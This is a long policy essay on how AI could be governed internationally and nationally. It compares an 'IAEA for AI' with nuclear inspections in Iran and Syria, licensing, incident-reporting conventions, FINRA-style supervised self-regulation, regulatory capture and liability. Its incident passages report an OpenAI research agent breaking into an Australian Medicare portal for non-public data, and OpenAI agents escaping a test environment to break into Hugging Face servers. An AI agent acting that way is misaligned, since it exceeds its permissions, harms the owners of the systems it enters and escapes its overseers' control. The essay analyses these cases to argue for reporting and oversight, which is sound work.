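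Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage expects monitoring to get harder quickly as the number of sites grows. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, which each cost billions of dollars. The largest hundred would be much harder, and the largest thousand harder still. Inspectors might also find it very difficult to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

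Inspections can reveal too little or too much, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and Reuel, 2025) discusses this trade-off between transparency and security. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. He would limit visits to the largest data centres and have inspectors check randomly chosen chips, mainly for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. This would protect the developer's models, but inspectors would learn little about them.

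Belfield's argument holds during the months when a developer trains a large model, but the critics are right about a model that already exists. Inspectors would therefore have to do most of their work before and during training.

### Iran

Inspectors also need a government that lets them in. An exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA then investigated Iran's hidden nuclear work until 2015, paused, and began a new investigation in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*).

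For a time the system worked roughly as its designers intended. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, credits the agency with supplying trusted evidence but stresses that enforcement depended on the major powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

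In May 2025 the IAEA reported that three undeclared sites in Iran had been part of an organised secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no evidence of a current programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that on 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

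Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where that plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how inspectors lost access in Iran. They left the country by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed on how to restart inspections. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying in November that inspectors had since visited almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran. But on 20 November, the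 day the agency's Board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran cancelled the September agreement.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. Since then, inspectors are known to have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September.

Inspectors have lost track of the nuclear material in Iran that matters most. When the first attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Inspectors should check such a stockpile every month, but by November 2026 they had not verified it for 17 months.

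Satellites have been a poor substitute. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Similarly, satellite images of an AI data centre could show that it was busy but not what it was doing.

Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. The Associated Press reported that Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its data confidential. Iran may have other motives, but governments might well raise the same objection to AI inspections, because a full list of a country's data centres would help anyone planning to attack them.

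On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. In October Grossi asked the Council for immediate access. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

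### Failing to detect and failing to enforce

People who say that the IAEA failed in Iran may mean that it missed something or that nobody acted on what it found. At Natanz, it failed to detect what Iran was doing. Since June 2025 the agency has known exactly which sites it cannot inspect and has told every member government. The main failure there is one of enforcement, which has also left inspectors without information about those sites. Military force damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections that could have shown what was left.

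Wasil also looks at Syria and Russia, but his examples there concern chemical weapons, which come under a different inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria also has a nuclear case.

| Case | Detection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Iran before 2002 | The IAEA missed the plant at Natanz | None until others exposed it |
| Iran, 2003–2015 | Inspectors documented years of undeclared work | Sanctions, then a negotiated deal |
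| Iran since June 2025 | Inspectors know what they cannot see | Referral to the Security Council, with no new sanctions by late November 2026 |
| Syria, nuclear | The IAEA learned of a suspected reactor only after Israel bombed it in 2007 | The Board referred Syria to the Security Council in 2011, which took no action |
| Syria, chemical | The OPCW found that Syria had used chemical weapons | The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021; Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council |
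| Russia, chemical | The United States accused Russia of using them in Ukraine; the OPCW had opened no full investigation by late 2024 | American sanctions |

Better instruments would have made little difference in Syria's chemical case, because the evidence was already strong. The OPCW can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice if a member asks for a "challenge inspection", but in the first 28 years of the chemical weapons treaty no member asked for one, of Russia or any other country. An AI agency could have a similar power and never use it, especially against the country that makes the most advanced chips or models.

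The IAEA kept its file on Syria's nuclear work open for more than 15 years, until a new government was willing to answer its questions. In September 2026, Grossi said the agency had resolved its remaining questions about the Assad government's nuclear work, and he credited the new authorities' cooperation, according to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

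AI may leave less time to respond to a violation than nuclear material does. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous steps in AI could be months, but might be only hours or minutes. The IAEA's Board took 15 months to go from finding Iran in breach to reporting it to the Security Council.

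## How much authority would an AI standard-setting body need?

The IAEA could report what it was unable to see in Iran, but only governments could act on its reports. The founders of an AI body would have to decide whether to give it more power than that. Existing proposals range from a panel that writes reports to an international organisation that trains the most dangerous models itself.

### From advice to ownership

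The weakest option is a body that publishes advice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to assess AI's risks and benefits, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate science. Governments would have a common account of the facts, and each would decide how to respond. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, warned that governments might try to influence the findings and that the experts would have little research to assess. A recent report by the climate panel drew on 14,000 scientific papers, far more than existed on the risks of advanced AI. The UN General Assembly has since agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*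 (2025).

A body with a little more influence writes standards that governments can put into law, as the IAEA does for reactor safety. Ho and colleagues call this an Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would also help governments apply the standards, and it might check whether they had. A small country could copy the standards instead of writing its own, and companies would face fewer conflicting rules. Many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, follow its standards. But international standard-setting is slow, and Ho and colleagues suggest a smaller group of countries with advanced AI could deal with urgent risks first.

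Licensing goes further because a developer needs permission before it acts. Belfield expected national governments to introduce licensing in stages. At first, a developer would only have to tell the regulator about a large training run. Eventually, it would need approval, based on a safety case, before starting the run, and a second approval before releasing the model. If independent tests did not show that the model was safe enough, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

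Belfield would add an International AI Agency above the national regulators. The agency would write common standards, help countries use AI and check compliance. It could begin by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised, then monitor chips remotely, and only much later inspect data centres. It would not issue licences itself. But when OpenAI's leaders wrote about superintelligence in 2023, they wanted an international authority that could restrict deployment.

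*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would judge countries instead of companies. It would examine whether a country had adequate AI laws and enforced them. In the paper's example, the country would have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's current threshold. Countries that passed would receive a certificate and would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. National regulators would deal with the developers, which should make it harder for other countries to learn the developers' secrets.

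Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet them and can bar airlines from the United States if their country doesn't. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same international minimum.

Sanctions usually suffer from a free-rider problem because each government would prefer others to bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could fall apart if a major market left. In support, they cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed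 to achieve their aims but those tied to trade did much better.

The import ban would be hard to apply to AI because a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a machine or write its software. An aircraft's nationality, by contrast, is shown by its registration number.

Chips are easier to stop at a border. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if it comes under IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless the International AI Agency had found it compliant. A country that lost access would keep its old chips, but Belfield argues that these go out of date so quickly that its developers would fall behind. The restrictions would affect few other buyers, since only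 about one chip in 400,000 is of this kind.

Belfield also describes chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining controls inside the chips with a worldwide register and export limits to create a "pause button" for very large training runs, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. Whoever issued the certificates could also shut down data centres in other countries, a power few governments would want a rival or a hacker to have.

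An international organisation would have the most power if it did the dangerous work itself, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Belfield's version for AI is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project and gradually absorb the other frontier projects at highly secure sites. Belfield thinks training will become too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries, and that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country.

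Ho and colleagues suggest a milder form of international ownership, an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models, but AI companies would still build the models. Ho and colleagues worry that the project could draw scarce safety experts away from those companies.

### A developer refuses a test

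Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in three weeks. An international standard requires two weeks of testing by outsiders to measure how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer refuses, because it trusts its own results and a rival is about to release a similar model. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Type of body | What it could do | Who would have to act | How soon |
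|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Publish a warning, if it heard about the refusal | Customers, investors and journalists | Days, with no certain effect |
| Standard-setter | Tell governments that the developer has ignored the standard | A regulator in a country that has made the test compulsory | Days to months, depending on the country's law |
| Licensing authority | Withhold permission for the release | The authority, and a court if the developer defies it | The same day |
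| Certifier of countries | Review American rules and withdraw the country's certificate | The US government, then its trading partners | A year or more |
| Agency with a chip agreement | Find the United States non-compliant | Governments of countries that make or export chips | Months; perhaps hours if the chips needed certificates |
| Owner of frontier projects | Postpone its own release | Its managers | The same day |

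A more powerful body is not always faster. Trade and chip sanctions could badly damage a country's economy, but they would come long after this release. If the developer had published the model's weights, nobody could take them back by then. The sanctions would also hurt thousands of companies because of one developer's decision.

They would be especially weak against the United States. Few governments would want to give up American AI products, and other countries could hardly cut off chips from the country whose companies design most of them. Belfield suggests that a government could stop a domestic developer from buying more chips until the developer complied. That would delay the developer's next model, but the model in the example has already finished training.

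Certification and chip controls are more useful for persuading a reluctant government to create a regulator, which could then stop the release. No US federal law currently requires this test. California could seek a fine if the developer had promised the test in its legally binding framework, and the EU's AI Office could order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market.

An owner could act as quickly as a licensing authority, but it might itself want to skip the test. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar conflict in 1956, when it wanted the Detroit reactor built and also had to decide whether the reactor was safe. An international owner would still need an outside regulator, and no government could easily supply one for a project that many governments owned.

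### The minimum powers

An international body could therefore do without the power to stop a release if it could turn to a public authority with that power. The IAEA turns to the Security Council, where a single permanent member can block action. An AI agreement could instead require each country to name a regulator that can suspend a release. If the international body reported a refused test, that regulator might have three days to order a suspension or publish its reasons for not ordering one. The final decision would remain with a national government, as most countries would insist.

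The body would first have to learn of any refusal to follow its standards. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines five sets of international security agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and relies on its members' reports. The Soviet Union joined the convention but ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. An AI body would need the right to see release plans and test results, and to examine a model before its public release.

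The body would also need its own technical staff. The developer in the example would probably say that its internal test was as good as the required one, and it might be right. Without its own experts, the body would have to take the developer's word or ask a competitor.

The standards must also change quickly, or the developer could fairly object that the test was out of date. Requiring every government to agree to each change would be a mistake. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, makes decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out.

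International shipping uses another method. Many amendments to the main treaty on safety at sea take effect automatically on a fixed date unless more than a third of its members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Governments can still block an amendment, but they can't delay it by doing nothing. An AI body could use the same procedure, allowing a few weeks for objections to technical details such as test questions, and longer for objections to changes in a developer's basic duties.

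None of these powers would last without secure funding. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, after the other members admitted Palestine, and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget. An AI body that depended on one government or a few developers would face the same risk, and it might hesitate to report a refusal by any of them.

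### Chernobyl and the Medicare portal

Even a developer that passes every test can have an accident, so the body would also need developers to report incidents. Governments quickly agreed to a similar duty for nuclear accidents. After the Soviet Union was slow to announce the Chernobyl accident, government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in less than four weeks. States adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. The drafters had a head start because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985.

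The convention applies to an accident that could send a significant amount of radioactive material into another country. The state where it happens must "forthwith" tell the countries the accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA, and give its time, place and nature. The state must then supply further details as it learns them, such as the likely cause, the amount of material released, the weather and the measures it is taking to protect people. Each member names a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA passes the warning on. The convention sets no penalty for a state that breaks these rules.

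An AI incident that began in Australia on 19 June 2026 shows the need for something similar. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

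OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
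| From that record to the email | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The Prime Minister's office therefore heard about the breach after three months. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident in less than three days, after Sweden had detected the radiation. Chernobyl did far more harm, but the difference in how people found out matters for a reporting rule. A reactor explosion is obvious to the operator and soon to the neighbours, while an AI agent can break into a foreign computer without anyone noticing, including the company that runs it.

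A deadline alone would have removed less than half of the delay. If OpenAI had been subject to New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard about the breach by 15 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did, but still eight weeks after the breach. Developers would also need a duty to look for incidents, such as by checking the records of their most capable agents every day for attempts to enter outside systems.

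Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory safety reports with fixed deadlines, and said that these should cover misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as well as hacking by agents.

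The review also criticised the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents assumed a malicious attacker. Officials were unsure whether a breach by a company's own research agent was something new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. Since 1990, nuclear officials have had a common scale that rates the severity of events from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident, such as Chernobyl). An AI body could publish a similar scale, so that officials would know whether a report needed a minister's immediate attention.

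In November the Australian government announced that it would make AI breach reports compulsory and create a regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A national law can bind foreign companies that do business in the country, so Australia does not have to wait for a treaty. But a developer whose agent had entered computers in 30 countries might owe 30 different reports under national laws. An international body could accept one report and send it to every country concerned.

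An AI convention would have to go further than the nuclear one and require each member to pass its own law making AI companies report incidents to the government. The nuclear convention puts the duty to warn other countries on states, and a government usually hears about a nuclear accident from the operator, which must report to its national regulator. The American government could not have warned Australia about a breach that OpenAI had not reported to it. California's law probably would not have helped, since it defines critical incidents mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, and reports go to a state office.

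It would also need a sensible threshold for reporting. Requiring reports of any unexpected behaviour would overwhelm the body with trivial cases, while requiring them only after serious harm would exclude near misses, which help to prevent such harm. Unauthorised entry into someone else's computer system would be a good place to start, because it is fairly easy to define and the victim has an obvious right to know. The first report should be confidential. OpenAI's email described a weakness in a government server, and publishing the email before Services Australia had fixed the weakness would have invited others to exploit it.

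### One body or many?

Some people think AI is too general for a single regulator. The same model can advise a doctor, screen job applicants and write software for a car. A medical regulator already knows how to judge a diagnostic tool, but an AI agency would have to learn medicine, employment law and road safety to judge all three uses. In 2023, the British government instead asked existing regulators to apply five common principles to AI in their own fields.

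This is a strong argument against one body for all uses of AI. Trager and colleagues nonetheless think a central agency would probably work better, partly because legislatures would struggle to write separate standards for every use. Ho and colleagues offer a better answer, which is to limit the international body to advanced systems that pose serious global risks. Sector regulators would remain responsible for how hospitals, banks and employers use AI.

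Nuclear regulation already divides some work this way. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a radioactive drug is safe and effective. The NRC or a state authority licenses the hospital that handles the material, so neither regulator has to be an expert in the other's field.

The Medicare breach shows why sector regulators would not be enough on their own. The agent was not a medical product, and OpenAI was running it internally in another country, so a health regulator would have had no reason to examine it beforehand. Supervisors of the developer would have been best placed to prevent the breach, but hardly anyone was doing that work in June 2026.

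If the body covered only frontier developers, it would have to decide how long to keep covering each model, because last year's frontier model may now be cheap and widely available. It would lose track of some dangerous models if it dropped each one as soon as a better one appeared, but its work would grow every year if it kept them all. It could remain responsible for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, whatever the model's age, and leave other harms to sector regulators.

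The two kinds of regulator would also have to share information. A medical regulator can test a diagnostic tool on patients' records, but it may not know if the developer later changes the underlying model. The frontier body could require developers to announce such changes, and the medical regulator could then decide whether to test the tool again.

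## How could power be divided between governments and AI companies?

Frontier developers have the models, the computers, most of the experts and the results of nearly every safety test. Governments make the laws, control exports, spend public money on AI and command police and armies. Officials can therefore stop a developer without being able to judge whether they should, and a developer may know that its own model is dangerous but have nobody to make it stop.

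US developers don't need a licence to release a model, but in June 2026 officials used trade rules to get a similar result. Anthropic temporarily took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because of American export controls, and OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request, according to 杨 in *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and technology executives complained that its measures were inconsistent and opaque.

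### Four arrangements

| | Pure self-regulation | Supervised self-regulation | Public regulator with private auditors | Public or joint ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The companies | An industry body, with a public regulator's approval | The regulator | The governments that own the project, with any company partners |
| Who votes? | Member companies | The body's board, and sometimes its members | The regulator's commissioners; companies can only comment | The owners |
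| Who pays? | Member companies | The industry, through compulsory fees | Taxpayers or the industry; companies often pay the auditors | Taxpayers and any company partners |
| Who sees confidential data? | Each company, which shares what it likes | The body's staff, and the regulator if it asks | The auditors and the regulator | The project's managers and owners |
| Who can overrule a decision? | Nobody, unless someone breaks a law | The regulator, then the courts | The courts | The owners |

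The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord are close to pure self-regulation. Companies can start such a scheme quickly and use their own experts, but a company that dislikes a rule can ignore it or leave. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

### FINRA and NERC

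Finance also has the best-known example of supervised self-regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. But it must send new rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which can reject them or change existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. The industry funds FINRA, which spends more than $1 billion a year, over twice the IAEA's regular budget.

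The electricity industry tried pure self-regulation first. After a huge blackout, power companies set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968 and wrote voluntary standards for the grid. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failure spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the voluntary standards.

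Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005. NERC still drafts them, and power companies and other interested groups vote on each draft, but a standard takes effect only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. Companies that violate a standard can be fined more than $1 million a day.

This system can move fast when the regulator insists. In April 2013, someone shot at a California substation and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC delivered it in 77 days, and FERC approved it that November. The process took less than nine months from order to approval, compared with at least 32 months for an IAEA standard.

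FERC can only send a draft standard back to NERC or order NERC to produce one; it cannot write a standard itself. An AI regulator would need the SEC's stronger power to change a rule's text, because a handful of developers could easily agree to keep the rule weak.

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with the industry's input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). 杨 adds that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped to draft the plan, under which the industry would pay for the body and the SEC would supervise it. That week Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar plan in which independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight and developers would supply the money and compute. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised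 the idea, though they are rivals. They may have thought it sensible or expected a lenient regulator. In September the administration signed the voluntary accord instead.

The SEC would be an odd supervisor for such a body. A supervisor has to understand a rule to know when to reject it, and the SEC, whose expertise is in brokers, knows very little about biological weapons.

FINRA's history shows why board seats matter. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar but avoided the odd eighths for many shares, so the gap between their buying and selling prices rarely fell below 25 cents, at their customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor for failing to police the dealers, and people from outside the industry then got a majority on its board. FINRA has now asked the SEC to let the industry have the majority again, according to Bureaucracy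 Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

An industry majority would be riskier in AI than in finance. FINRA's thousands of members have different interests, but five or six frontier developers could write rules that suit them all and keep new competitors out.

A FINRA for AI would also have to survive constitutional challenges in court. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper on this question by the law professor Kevin Frazier. He thinks existing government systems cannot detect the risks of advanced models or judge the developers' precautions, which is the main reason to involve a private body. But American courts expect a public agency to keep control of any private body that helps it regulate. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the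 SEC could review the decision. An industry body that wanted to halt a dangerous AI release might similarly need a public agency that could confirm the order within a day or two.

### Private auditors and public owners

A public regulator could instead write the rules itself and leave much of the checking to private auditors. The EU is closest to this, since its Code of Practice normally requires outside evaluators and the AI Office can challenge a developer's conclusions. The regulator would then need to employ fewer highly paid specialists, but still enough to recognise a bad audit.

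Governments could also own the developers or share ownership with them. Belfield proposes such a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partners would increase their investment only as they learned from a pilot project, and would finally seek agreements with rival countries. Members would join partly to get advanced chips.

Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies have found sums that large without governments, as Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments shows. A partnership would therefore have to attract developers with something other than money, or force them to join.

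Belfield hopes the project would be less adversarial than a national one. That may be true among allies, but China would probably see an American-led group with privileged access to chips as an attempt to keep China behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The partners would also judge the safety of a project they had paid for.

Supervised self-regulation looks like the most practical of the four options for the United States. It can use the developers' money and expertise while a public authority makes the final decisions. It would fail if the developers came to control that authority too.

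### How developers could capture a regulator

Companies can gain influence over a regulator through its income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could choose between several federal regulators, which were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. One of these regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision, got more than a tenth of its income from Washington Mutual. The office was lenient with the bank, which collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. Fees from AI developers are safe enough if a law sets them by a formula, such as a share of revenue, and no developer can escape them by choosing another regulator.

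People also move between the two sides. Of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, Jasmine Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge in a field with few experts, so banning them would do more harm than good. But an inspector who hopes for a job at a company may not want to annoy it. Making inspectors wait a year or two before joining a developer they have inspected would reduce the temptation, and the regulator could pay them while they wait.

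Even an honest regulator may see only what a company shows it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on Boeing's own analysis when it approved the 737 MAX airliner. During development, Boeing had made one automatic control system more powerful without key FAA officials knowing. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would need a legal right to access the original test records and the model itself, and enough compute to repeat the most important tests.

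Auditors may also depend for income on the company they audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron went bankrupt the next year. Congress then restricted the other work that auditors can do for their clients and created a public board to inspect them, but companies still pay their own auditors.

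An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Half kept hiring their own. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

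An AI regulator could copy this almost exactly by collecting a fee from every developer, choosing the auditor and repeating some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can audit a frontier model. Under the White House Accord, each company still chooses its own auditor.

### OpenAI's dismissals

An auditor also depends on employees being willing to talk. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed Wang, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak.

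OpenAI said its investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job.

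A letter to OpenAI's safety committees by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives their side:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation. He tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still developing as the work went on.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
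- Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive whose inbox she had been helping with. She had already asked the IT department to remove her access, and she reported the mistake within minutes.

They also deny leaking a story to the press about less monitorable models.

OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions. But OpenAI wrote the rules, decided who had broken them and chose the penalty, in a dispute partly about its own outside investigator. Even if it acted fairly, its employees now have a reason to share less with the next evaluator.

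Nuclear workers who report safety concerns have better legal protection than AI workers. An American nuclear operator may not punish an employee for taking a safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If it fires one for doing so, the Labor Department can order it to reinstate them, and the NRC can fine it. California's AI law protects some employees who warn public authorities or certain people inside their company, but it doesn't cover warnings to outside evaluators such as METR. An AI law could give approved evaluators the same status as a regulator, list the few things that employees may not tell them, and let an outside official review any dismissal.

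On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

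In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on an approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

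OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. That is fair, and writing a standard would be a good early job for an AI standard-setting body. It could begin with a right that Apollo Research negotiated for itself, to explain publicly what limits the company had placed on Apollo's work.

### Making developers pay for accidents

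If AI developers have to pay for the damage they cause, they have their own reasons to look for dangers, so a regulator needs to know less. American nuclear operators have had a special system of liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused it. Each can owe up to $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one in California that closed decades ago. If that money might not be enough, the owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.

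$500 million + (95 × $158 million) + (95 × $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

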